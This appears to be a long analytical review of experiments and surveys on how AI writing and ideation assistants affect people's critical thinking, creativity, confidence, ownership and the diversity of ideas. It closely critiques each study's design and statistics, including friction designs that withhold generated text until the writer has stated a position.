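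The effect of lost practice may be harder to detect in creative work. Fraction problems reuse a few methods, so ten minutes of practice can help with the next problem, but ten minutes of writing rarely improves anyone's writing noticeably. A short experiment could therefore find no loss of skill even if letting a model write the drafts for months would cause one.

There is little direct evidence on persistence in creative work. Kumar and colleagues asked people to list unusual uses for objects, but the two-minute limit left them little opportunity to give up. A better test would remove the assistant, let people list ideas for as long as they liked, and record when they stopped.

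## Which workers disengage: trust, confidence and thinking habits

The same assistant can affect people differently. In Grace Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, people who had asked GPT-5 for hints did about as well afterwards as people who never had it, while people who had asked for answers did worse. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by how much people trust AI, how confident they are in themselves and how closely they monitor their own thinking.

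### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT, and about 72 per cent were under 35. Each person described three recent uses, which gave 936 usable examples. About 40 per cent involved creating something, and the rest involved finding information or getting advice. For each example, people said whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the result.

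People reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59 per cent. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. Both associations held after the researchers accounted for task type, age, occupation and people's general tendency to reflect on their work.

A plausible reason is that someone who knows a task well can spot what is wrong with an AI's answer, while someone who trusts the AI sees little reason to look. But less critical thinking isn't always overreliance, and the researchers couldn't check how good the AI's output was. Lee and colleagues also point out that someone who uses AI text unedited may have judged carefully that it needed no editing.

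### From doing the task to overseeing it

People generally said that thinking took less effort with AI. But those who were confident in their own skills tended to report more effort, particularly in evaluating and applying the AI's answers. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from carrying out a task to overseeing it, with people spending less time gathering information or drafting and more time checking the output and fitting it to their needs. One teacher, for example, asked an image generator for a picture about hand washing, noticed that it had no soap dispensers, and rewrote the prompt.

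In their written answers, 125 of the 319 people described checking output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. Only 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI cited, and six mentioned working out their goal before using the tool.

People mostly described checking, and the survey may have encouraged this. Before it began, the researchers explained critical thinking with examples such as checking the tone of an email, verifying code and looking for bias in data, which are all ways of checking finished output.

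### Limits of a single survey

These results can't show that AI caused anyone to think less. Suppose an accountant uses ChatGPT to reword a routine email and to draft a memo on a new tax rule. She trusts it with the email and barely reads the result, but she doubts it will get the tax law right, so she checks every line of the memo. Her answers would link trust to less critical thinking, even if she read the email less carefully only because a clumsy email matters less than a wrong memo. She may also have barely checked her emails before ChatGPT existed, in which case her checking hasn't declined.

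The survey also had no earlier measurement and no comparison group without AI. Causation could run the other way, with people who dislike checking persuading themselves that the AI is reliable. Respondents also had to judge from memory how much effort a task would have taken without AI, yet participants in Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment did not notice the chatbot's effects on their thinking even right after the task.

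### ChatGPT in a consulting firm

A field experiment avoids some of these problems. In *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly gave ChatGPT accounts to about half of 250 employees at a Chinese technology consulting firm. The experiment began on 7 August 2023, when ChatGPT was far weaker than current models, and the final survey followed eight days later. Employees with accounts used them about 34 times on average, and nobody in the control group reported using ChatGPT.

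Supervisors, who did not know about the experiment, rated each employee's creativity over the week. Two outside raters scored employees' written suggestions for protecting staff privacy in a digital workplace. All scales ran from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, rated by supervisors | 3.05 | 4.14 | 1.25 |
| Novelty, rated by outsiders | 2.78 | 3.11 | 0.35 |
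| Usefulness, rated by outsiders | 2.87 | 3.15 | 0.33 |

The outside ratings are probably the better guide to the size of the effect. A gain of 1.25 standard deviations in a week is very large, and supervisors may have been responding partly to faster or more polished work. The outside raters saw only the text, although some employees could have had ChatGPT write it.

Sun and colleagues propose that ChatGPT helps by providing "cognitive job resources", which are useful information and the freedom to take mental breaks, switch between hard and easy tasks, and choose how to work. They expected the benefit to depend on metacognition, which is planning, monitoring and checking one's own thinking. For example, a consultant who notices that she doesn't understand a client's industry can ask ChatGPT about it, while one who hasn't noticed may ask for a finished proposal and not learn what she needed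 to know about the industry.

Employees rated their own metacognitive habits with statements such as "I kept track of how effective my approach was". ChatGPT raised self-reported resources by 1.01 points among employees one standard deviation above the average and by 0.26 points among those one standard deviation below it, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, reported that ChatGPT increased creativity "only for employees who have strong metacognitive strategies". That overstates the result. ChatGPT's effect on resources became significant at a thinking-habits score of 3.49, below the employee average of 4.07. If the scores follow a bell curve, about five in six employees were above that threshold, so the effect didn't require unusually strong habits.

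That threshold also applies to resources, not to creativity. In the full statistical model, each additional point on the habits scale increased ChatGPT's effect on resources by 0.62 points, and each point of resources went with 0.23 points of supervisor-rated creativity. But habits also had a separate influence on ChatGPT's creativity effect, estimated at −0.17 points, which was not significant. Together these give:

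0.62 × 0.23 − 0.17 ≈ −0.03

So supervisors saw about the same gain in employees with good and poor habits. The outside ratings fit the theory better, because the same calculation for novelty gives a difference of about 0.55 points in favour of better habits. But much of that difference comes from employees without ChatGPT, among whom those with better habits wrote less novel answers, which the theory doesn't predict.

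The resources explanation is also incomplete, accounting for about 0.14 points of the 0.84-point total effect on supervisor-rated creativity in the same set of models. Employees reported their habits and their resources in the same survey at the end of the week, so someone who felt the week had gone well may have rated both highly. The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT improved how others rated people's work, but weaker evidence about who benefited. It did not test afterwards how employees performed without ChatGPT, and Sun and colleagues warn that prolonged use might reduce learning and independent thinking.

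### Metacognitive disengagement

Sun and colleagues treated metacognition as a habit that people bring to their work. Xiao, Men and Zhang (2026) instead asked whether AI help can suppress it. In *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration*, they define metacognitive disengagement as an immediate reduction in planning, monitoring and reflection during a task. It differs from cognitive offloading because a person can hand work to an AI and still check the result carefully.

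In the first experiment, 150 people recruited online used a chat assistant to write a proposal for a smart-home product. For half of them, the assistant suggested features, described target customers and commented on drafts. For the others, it only gave brief answers to factual questions. Afterwards everyone rated nine statements from 1 to 7, including "I rarely spent time planning the steps to solve the problem". Average disengagement was 4.82 with full help and 3.96 with facts only (d = 0.67). A second experiment, in which 162 people designed services for children and older people, had a very similar result.

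The third experiment tested whether delegating thinking to the assistant lowered the quality of the work. The researchers asked 176 people to plan improvements to a public space. They told half to make full use of the assistant and minimise effortful thinking, and the other half to produce the core of the plan themselves and use the assistant for facts. The first group reported more disengagement (5.02 against 3.87), and three experts who did not know about the groups rated its plans lower for quality (3.95 against 4.78 out of 7).

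The difference in disengagement is partly built into the design, because people the researchers had told to avoid effortful thinking would naturally report less of it. The difference in quality is more informative. Xiao and colleagues compared two ways of using an assistant and had no group without AI, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues' experiment, in which product-design teams with early AI help did better than teams without AI. Xiao and colleagues' assistant also worked from prepared templates and a fixed knowledge base, and full help from a better model might have produced better plans.

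The last experiment tested when disengagement does the most harm. Its 240 participants designed either an employee benefits plan for a company of 50, with a short explanation, or one for a company of 500 that addressed costs, risks and the needs of different departments. Delegation increased disengagement by about the same amount in both tasks. But each additional point of disengagement was associated with a 0.41-point drop in quality on the simple task and a 0.75-point drop on the complex one. One likely reason is that people who don't plan their work leave more out when a task has many required parts.

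Self-rated AI literacy had a similar role. It did not significantly change how much delegation increased disengagement, but it did change how much that disengagement appeared to lower quality. Xiao and colleagues estimated that delegation lowered quality through disengagement by 0.74 points among people with low literacy and by 0.14 points among people with high literacy, a loss too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest that people with high literacy stayed more vigilant, but then delegation should have increased their disengagement less, and the study found no significant difference. These people may instead have been better at getting good answers from the assistant, or better at the task.

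The researchers did not randomly assign disengagement or literacy, so these last results are correlations, even though they come from an experiment. The nine statements also measure what people noticed and were willing to admit about their own thinking, which is the main weakness of Lee and colleagues' survey too.

### Moderate and heavy use

If full help from AI makes people think less and no help leaves them short of ideas, a moderate amount might be best. In *Human–AI synergy*, Cristofaro and Giardino report that it was. In March 2025, they gave 123 people who worked in product innovation up to 90 minutes to improve a modular cleaning device. One group had no AI, another could have up to 15 exchanges with ChatGPT (version 4), and a third had to have at least 16.

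| Average result | No AI | 1–15 exchanges | 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on task | 30.3 | 50.2 | 35.5 |
| Ideas | 3.1 | 12.3 | 7.2 |
| Total originality score | 3.0 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Overconfidence | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

(Overconfidence is the gap between people's ratings of their own ideas and the experts' ratings, on a seven-point scale.)

These figures can't all be right. Experts gave each idea 1 to 3 points for originality, and the paper describes a person's score as the sum of those points. An average of 12.3 ideas would therefore give an average score of at least 12.3, not 6.2. The test statistics don't match the reported averages and standard deviations either. For time on task, those imply an F value of about 417, but the paper reports 18.42.

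Cristofaro and Giardino measured cognitive engagement by minutes on task. They interpreted extra minutes as deeper thought in the main experiment, but associated them with cognitive overload in the pilot study that set the limit of 15 exchanges. The group without AI also worked on paper while the others worked online, which may partly explain why it produced few ideas. Moderate use may well be better than heavy use, but this experiment is poor evidence for that and gives little reason to adopt 15 exchanges as a general limit.

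### Does low confidence lead to reliance?

Lee and colleagues found more critical thinking among people who were confident in themselves. This may be because self-doubt leads people to rely on AI. The reliance may also cause the self-doubt, because people build confidence in writing largely by succeeding at it themselves.

In *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, Du and Yu (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They surveyed 387 students of Chinese language and literature at three universities in February, April, September and November 2025, and 298 completed all four surveys. On five-point scales, students rated how much they relied on AI for literary writing and how confident they were that they could write poems, prose and stories themselves.

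An ordinary comparison would mix up two patterns. Some students may always be less confident and more reliant than others, without either trait affecting the other. Du and Yu therefore split each score in two:

score = the student's usual level + deviation from it at that time

They then used the deviations in one survey to predict the deviations in the next:

next reliance deviation = a × reliance deviation + b × confidence deviation + error

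A matching equation predicts confidence. Suppose a student usually scores 3.2 for confidence but drops to 2.2 after harsh comments on a short story. If her reliance was at its usual level before, the estimates for reliance imply that it will be about 0.24 points higher at the next survey.

A fall in confidence tended to precede a rise in reliance (standardised path coefficient −0.276, p < 0.001). The path from reliance to later confidence was −0.085 (p = 0.072), significantly weaker than the first (p = 0.003 for the difference).

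Reliance may still reduce confidence. The estimate and its standard error give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.01, which includes both a modest loss of confidence and no effect. Among students who completed all four surveys, the path was statistically significant (−0.100, p = 0.037). Du and Yu calculate that their study had only a 53 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they estimated, and they call the question open. A loss of confidence might also take longer than a year to appear.

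The stronger path doesn't prove causation either. Comparing students with their own usual level removes stable differences between them, but not the effects of events that change both confidence and AI use. A difficult course could lower a student's confidence early in the term and push her towards AI when deadlines arrive. Still, the order of events suggests that AI eroding confidence isn't the only reason low confidence and AI use are linked. It also makes it more likely that self-doubt came first for some respondents in Zhu and colleagues' survey.

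If self-doubt drives much of the reliance on AI, restricting AI would not address the cause. Du and Yu recommend ungraded drafts made without AI early in a course, with feedback on what each student did well, but they have not tested this.

Qin and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that relying on AI can also lower confidence. People who had GPT-4 from the start lost some of their creative self-efficacy, but the experiment used a single task and nobody checked whether the drop lasted. Low confidence and reliance may therefore reinforce each other. Self-doubt may increase reliance within weeks, while any lasting loss of confidence may build up more slowly. To test properly whether self-doubt increases reliance, researchers could randomly vary the feedback that writers receive on an unassisted draft, then log how much they use AI on the next one.

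## Assistants that rewrite ideas and assistants that ask questions

How much thinking people hand over to an AI system also depends on how the system works. A language model can rewrite a person's idea, or it can ask questions and leave the rewriting to the person. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) compared the two approaches in *Partnering with Generative AI*. Both led to better-rated ideas than working alone, but the ideas the model rewrote were more alike, and people felt less ownership of them.

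In the first experiment, 486 people in the UK proposed new uses for car parts such as cameras, sensors, lights and speakers. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is much weaker than those of late 2026. One group worked without AI, and another could chat freely with the model. People in the other three groups first wrote down an idea of their own. The model then rewrote the idea for one group, suggested alternatives and ways to develop them for another, and asked questions in the third.

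### One idea in both modes

One participant in the question group began with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. In the rewriting group, GPT-4.1 would have been told to make this idea more novel, useful and detailed in at most 40 words. It might have suggested, to give an invented example, mounting cameras from scrapped cars around a living room and having them turn towards whoever is speaking, so that grandparents can follow a family call. The participant could then edit the text or submit it unchanged. The researchers examined 20 conversations from each AI group, and in 90 per cent of those from the rewriting group, the participant had accepted the new version without adding anything.

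In the question group, the model instead pointed out that car cameras can work in low light and infrared. The participant then thought of using them to detect threats and improve personal security. The procedure also included an analogy from another field to prompt a second alternative. Participants then chose one of their three ideas and answered questions about details such as who would use it and what problem it would solve.

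The participant, not the model, came up with the security idea. But the fact about infrared was a strong hint, so the experiment doesn't show that questions would have worked as well without the information that came with them.

### Results for car parts

Four people who worked on innovation at a car manufacturer rated each idea's originality and usefulness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. They measured diversity as the average distance between each idea's embedding and the centre of the other ideas in its group. Participants rated their sense of ownership and mental effort.

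| Condition | Quality (1–7) | Idea diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57.4 |
| Unmodified model | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50.0 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 40.9 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60.0 |

Only people whose assistant rewrote their ideas (d = 0.55) or asked them questions (d = 0.36) produced significantly better ideas than people working alone. The difference in quality between those two groups could easily be due to chance.

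In the study by Maier and colleagues, people whose assistant asked questions felt more ownership than people whose assistant rewrote their ideas (d = 0.57), but they scored 0.4 points lower on ownership than people who worked without AI. Maier and colleagues conclude that questions preserve ownership, but their planned comparisons did not include the one between the question group and the group without AI. That difference is large enough to be significant in a simple test of the two groups.

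The diversity results need more caution. Ideas in the question group were more varied than rewritten ones (d = 0.76), but so were the ideas of people who used the unmodified model, possibly because some of those people strayed from the task. Across all participants, ideas further from the centre tended to be lower in quality (r = −0.26), so some of the diversity may come from confused or off-topic ideas. Rewriting also gave ideas a similar length and style. For instance, two of the three examples of rewritten ideas in the paper begin with the word "Transform". Embeddings can pick up these similarities.

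The researchers also measured how far each person's first and final ideas were from the centre of the group's first ideas. The distance rose by 0.07 with questions and fell by 0.09 with rewriting. These changes are hard to compare because the rewriting group started much further out, at about 0.50 compared with 0.37. One likely reason is that only this group had to keep its first ideas to ten words. The final distances were similar, at about 0.41 for rewriting and 0.43 for questions.

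### Social loafing

Maier and colleagues explain the results partly through social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Someone in a large brainstorming session may stop looking for ideas because others are supplying them. The researchers suggest that people can treat an AI assistant the same way, losing motivation when they have little control over the result and settling for whatever the model produces. An assistant that asks questions should help because it doesn't give people a finished idea to settle for.

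The study measured effort only by asking people two questions, how demanding the task was and how hard they had worked. The answers fit the theory: people in the rewriting group reported much less effort than people without AI, and people in the question group reported slightly more. But loafing means holding back effort that the task still needs, and people in the rewriting group may have reported less effort because the model had already improved their ideas and left them little to do.

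The sampled conversations also seem to support the theory. Everyone in the question group added substantial details or a new idea of their own, while 80 per cent of people in the suggestion group added nothing or only details that the model had already mentioned. But this difference is partly due to the experiment's design, because people in the question group had to type answers to continue, and the model gave them few details to copy.

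Effort alone doesn't explain which ideas were better. The suggestion group reported almost as much effort as the question group, yet its ideas were not significantly better than unaided ones. Across all participants, reported effort was almost unrelated to idea quality (r = 0.04). Questions may have helped by directing effort towards gaps in the idea, or by supplying useful facts.

### Results for student products

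In the second experiment, 640 people each invented a product for UK university students that would cost less than £40. Everyone's first idea now had the same limit of 15 words. The researchers added a group in which the model rewrote ideas in steps, each time offering several complete versions to choose from. Students rated the results.

The researchers reported differences between groups (Cohen's d) instead of each group's average. This table measures quality against the group that worked without AI, and diversity and ownership against the group whose ideas the model rewrote once. The figures marked ≈ come from subtracting one reported difference from another.

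| Condition | Quality | Idea diversity | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| Unmodified model | −0.08 | ≈ 0.87 | ≈ −0.51 |
| Suggestions | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.20 |
| Rewriting, once | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewriting, in steps | 0.39 | ≈ 0.25 | ≈ −0.84 |
| Questions | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Questions and rewriting again improved quality, and questions again led to more varied ideas and a greater sense of ownership than a single rewrite. The other diversity results were less consistent. Suggestions led to less varied ideas than questions in the first experiment, but more varied ideas in this one. The unmodified model also led to more varied ideas than questions did. Maier and colleagues suggest that because a product has to meet a real need, people may have used the suggestions as inspiration instead of adopting them.

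People felt the least ownership of their ideas when the model rewrote them in steps, perhaps because they were choosing between ideas the model had written. But these ideas did better when students rated their willingness to buy from 1 to 7. They averaged 2.50, and ideas developed with the assistant that asked questions averaged 2.51, compared with 2.34 for unaided ideas. Ideas the model had rewritten once averaged 2.24, despite their higher quality ratings.

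A designer who wants both good ideas and a sense of ownership therefore has some reason to prefer an assistant that asks questions. But neither experiment tested people without AI afterwards, and in Kumar and colleagues' study, people who had received coaching did worse when they later worked alone.

### Short stories with AI ideas

An experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, is a major source of the concern that AI help makes people's work more alike. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

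Stories by writers who could request five ideas from an AI scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness than unaided stories. The usefulness score included whether a publisher might want to develop the story into a book. Less creative writers, as measured by a word test beforehand, gained the most, while the most creative gained little.

Stories by writers who could get ideas from GPT-4 were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher with one idea available and 0.72 points higher with five than it was for unaided stories. These differences are small, about a tenth of the range among unaided stories. The aided stories were also about 5 per cent more similar to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories, which suggests that writers had anchored on those ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare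 this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from using AI while readers get a narrower range of stories.

AI may reduce the diversity of ideas partly because models produce similar ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues pooled five datasets and found that, in all five, ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were more alike than people's ideas. If this similarity is part of the cause, varying the model's output should help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the story experiment with plots from ten AI personas and attributed the loss of diversity to everyone using AI in the same way.

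### When AI examples increase diversity

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result. In the experiment, 844 volunteers ranked a set of example uses for everyday objects, then suggested creative uses of their own, one idea at a time. The examples came from earlier participants, either alone or mixed with examples from ChatGPT-3.5. People who saw many AI examples produced ideas that were more varied as a group but no more original. The increase in variety was modest, with a Cliff's delta of 0.26 to 0.31, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every value in one group is higher than every value in the other.

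The most important difference from the story experiment is the comparison group. Doshi and Hauser compared AI help with working alone, while everyone in this experiment saw other people's ideas. Each idea became an example for the next participants, and without AI the ideas grew more alike over time. AI examples seem to have interrupted that trend. People also saw the AI's ideas mixed with human ones and did not ask for them, so they had less reason to build their answers around a single AI idea.

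*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks that passed stories along. Diversity rose over time in networks of people and AI, and fell in networks of AI alone.

A formula from Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, helps to explain why a mixture can be more varied than either of its parts. Suppose a fraction x of people use AI. Two texts chosen at random may both be unaided, both be AI-assisted, or be one of each, so the expected difference between them is:

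diversity = (1 − x)² × D_H + x² × D_A + 2x(1 − x) × D_HA

D_H is the average difference between two unaided texts, D_A between two assisted texts, and D_HA between an unaided text and an assisted one. As an invented example, let these be 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70. With nobody using AI, diversity is 0.60. With 30 per cent using it, diversity rises slightly:

0.49 × 0.60 + 0.09 × 0.40 + 0.42 × 0.70 ≈ 0.62

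If everyone uses AI, the diversity of the texts falls to 0.40. A few AI-assisted texts add something different, but once most texts are AI-assisted, they mainly resemble one another. The mixed examples in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment may also have added variety, if some people followed the AI's ideas and others followed human ones.

### Similar ideas and similar wording

A model can make people's ideas more alike, or only their wording. Dong and Yakura tested this in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) with 644 people who wrote metaphors for experiences such as a boring class. GPT-4o gave some of them complete metaphors with explanations. Others wrote their own metaphor first, and GPT-4o then suggested ways to explain it.

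The metaphors became more alike only when GPT-4o supplied ideas for them. This is partly due to the experiment's design, since people in the other AI group had finished their metaphors before they saw any suggestions. When the researchers included the explanations in the comparison, that group's texts were also more alike than unaided ones. So at least part of the lower diversity that Maier and colleagues found with rewriting may be in the wording.

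Nguyen and colleagues had people write short stories and scientific hypotheses with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025. Texts were more varied when the model supplied ideas and people did the writing than when the roles were reversed. With AI ideas and human writing, the hypotheses were even more varied than unaided ones. These results don't necessarily contradict Dong and Yakura's, because the studies measured different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared whole texts, in which wording counts for a lot, while Dong and Yakura's main measure covered only the metaphor, which people could easily adopt in full.

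Other experiments suggest that the amount of work people leave to the model matters too. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), stories became more similar in genre only when AI did most of the creative work and people mainly approved it. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports a cartoon-caption experiment in which AI reduced diversity when it generated ideas but not when it only helped people choose between their own.

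### The Venice experiment

AI wording may make texts more alike, but it can also improve their ratings. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) had 360 people, mostly economics students, write about 150 words in a Venice laboratory on what they would create if they could create it just by thinking. Of these, 212 could use an OpenAI model, which the researchers call ChatGPT-4.2, however they liked. Four people rated each text's creativity from 1 to 10.

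Access to the model raised scores by about 0.3 points. People who used it scored 0.41 points higher than people without access, but those who had access and sent no queries scored no higher than people without it. The researchers conclude that the gain comes from active use. But participants with access chose whether to use the model, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways.

Scores rose with the number of queries (q) and then fell, according to this estimate:

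change in score = 0.269q − 0.017q²

The curve peaks at about eight queries (0.269 / (2 × 0.017)). This is not a reliable limit for users. People with access sent only about three queries on average, so the evidence for a decline after eight comes from relatively few people. Some of them may have sent many queries because they were struggling.

Atzori and colleagues then examined why people who asked the model for ideas got higher scores. They measured how closely each final text matched the wording of the model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for ideas was associated with a 0.303-point increase in this similarity, and each full point of similarity went with 0.848 points of creativity:

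0.303 × 0.848 ≈ 0.26

The total difference in creativity was 0.44 points, so later use of AI wording accounts for more than half of it. The researchers call the direct effect of asking for ideas negligible, but their estimate of it is 0.19 points, which is too uncertain to rule out that it is larger than the effect through wording. The effect through wording narrowly missed statistical significance once they accounted for text length, gender and creative ability.

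The similarity measure also can't show who wrote the words first. If someone pastes in a draft and the model returns it with light corrections, the final text will closely match the model's answer even though the person wrote most of it. A high score may reflect either copying or light editing of the person's own work.

The experiment offers a limited test of the loafing explanation. Some participants earned more for higher ratings, some competed for a prize, and others were entered in a lottery regardless of their performance. Rewarding good work should reduce loafing, but the three payment schemes led to no significant differences in how often people used AI or how much of its wording they kept. The test is limited because using the model's text was associated with higher ratings, so even a highly motivated writer had good reason to rely on it.

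## Withholding generated text until the writer has a position

An assistant can also hold back its text until the writer has done some of the work. This is productive friction, an obstacle that designers add to a tool to make people think before they get help. Writers who already have a position should be less prone to reactive writing, which Bhat and colleagues described as the habit of judging suggested ideas instead of proposing one's own.

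### Cognitive forcing

The idea comes partly from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors reconsider a first impression. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested them on people taking advice from an AI. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, offered suggestions with explanations.

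In some versions, people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. In the three forcing versions, they either made their own choice first and revised it after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48 per cent with a forcing version. Forcing raised correct answers on these questions from 8 to 27 per cent, but people without AI got 49 per cent right, so forcing removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy.

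The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than waiting.

People found the forcing versions more complex, but on average they did not like or trust them significantly less. The evidence of a trade-off is mainly correlational. People who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, possibly because catching an AI's mistakes gives people good reason to trust it less. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who also liked the forcing versions less.

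### Friction in writing tools

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. The group that only identified an assumption missed the fewest errors, but it did significantly better only than the group that only considered a failed step, not the group that did neither.

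The paper's adjusted analysis reports the opposite, that looking for assumptions made feedback less accurate. It also reverses the order of all four groups and of the tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have accidentally modelled wrong answers instead of right ones. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence either way.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, added six obstacles to a GPT-4o chatbot and had 24 people write short paragraphs with each. One made people write a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. It added the least frustration and raised people's ratings of ownership from 2 to about 3 on a five-point scale, but they later remembered their paragraphs no better than with an ordinary chatbot. They remembered more after using a version that only asked questions (0.78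 out of 1, compared with 0.38). Having to write the final text may therefore help memory more than having to answer first.

With each of the six obstacles, the task took longer on average than writing without AI. Some people also got around the obstacles, and when the chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, one participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters. The people who most need an obstacle may be the least willing to accept it. *Drag or Traction* (2026) describes a participant who copied AI output word for word and rejected friction outright.

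### Unlocking text with a position and a claim

In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), Su, Rimell and colleagues made access to generated text depend on what the writer had already written. In this Google DeepMind experiment, 398 people from five countries each wrote at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources, two favourable and two critical. The assistant ran on a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model than most of the other experiments used.

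The assistant had two modes. In tutor mode it could discuss the writer's own ideas and explain how arguments work in general, but it was instructed not to suggest arguments, judge the essay or write any of it. In generation mode it could do all of these.

One group had no AI, and another could use generation mode from the start, as with an ordinary chatbot. A third began in tutor mode and unlocked generation mode by stating a position and at least one supporting claim. A language model checked the draft for these, and a circle on the screen showed progress. In an invented example, "Companies should adopt a four-day week" would fill half the circle, and "because rested staff make fewer mistakes" would fill the rest.

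One participant in this group began by asking for the best strategy for a working week. The tutor declined to choose one and pointed to the sources. A few messages later, the participant noticed that a Swedish trial relied on sleep diaries and said a tracking device would have been better. Generation mode opened after 29 minutes, and the participant finished the essay without asking it for anything. According to the paper, the essay had also reached 200 words when the mode opened, although the paper's description of the rule doesn't mention length.

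### Thinking first or just waiting

Someone who unlocks generation after nine minutes has stated a position, but has also spent nine minutes with the tutor and without generated text. A comparison with the ordinary chatbot can't show which of these matters. Su and colleagues therefore added a fourth group, in which each person was matched to someone in the third and got generation after the same delay. If Ana unlocked generation after nine minutes, her counterpart Ben also got it after nine minutes with the tutor, even if his page was blank. If stating a position matters, Ana should do better than Ben, and if only the delay or the tutor matters, they should do about equally well.

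The comparison only partly worked. In the matched-time group, 34 of 94 people never got generation mode: 12 finished too early, eight had a counterpart who never unlocked it, and a timer fault affected 14. In the group that had to state a position, nine of 107 never unlocked it. Of the 60 people in the matched-time group who did get it, 22 had already stated a position and a claim, so their experience was much the same as their counterparts'.

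The researchers also recruited the matched-time group later, because they needed the unlocking times first. Random assignment makes the first three groups comparable, but people who signed up later may have differed in ways nobody measured. The researchers could have avoided this by randomly dividing the later recruits between the two rules.

### Time, effort and accuracy

After the essay, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, this time without AI help. Four passages either misreported evidence or drew a conclusion that the evidence did not support. People had to spot each flaw and say which type it was.

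| Average result | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Text after a position | Text at a matched time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Prompts sent | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Flaws found | 45% | 49% | 49% | 53% |
| Found flaws given the right type | not reported | 78% | 90% | 84% |
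| Flaws found and given the right type | not reported | 38% | 44% | 45% |

(The percentages of flaws found are calculations from other figures in the paper.)

People who had to state a position spent almost five minutes longer on the essay than people with the ordinary chatbot (p = 0.021). They also reported more effort (5.15 against 4.47 out of 7, p < 0.001) and copied less. But the matched-time group did not differ significantly from those who had to state a position on any of these measures. So the extra effort probably came from the delay or the tutor, and the rule about stating a position added little.

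The rule did have two advantages over matched timing. People sent more prompts (p = 0.005) and judged the passages 2.9 minutes faster (p = 0.039). Some of the extra prompts may only have been replies to the tutor, which often answered a question with another question.

Su and colleagues suggest that the judging was faster because people who engaged with the sources early understood them better. But people without AI had done all the thinking themselves, so they should also have been fast, and they took 21 minutes. People who spent longer on the essay may instead have hurried through the second task, since total time did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the matched-time group also wrote for longer and hurried less, so either the rule made some difference or the later recruits were more patient.

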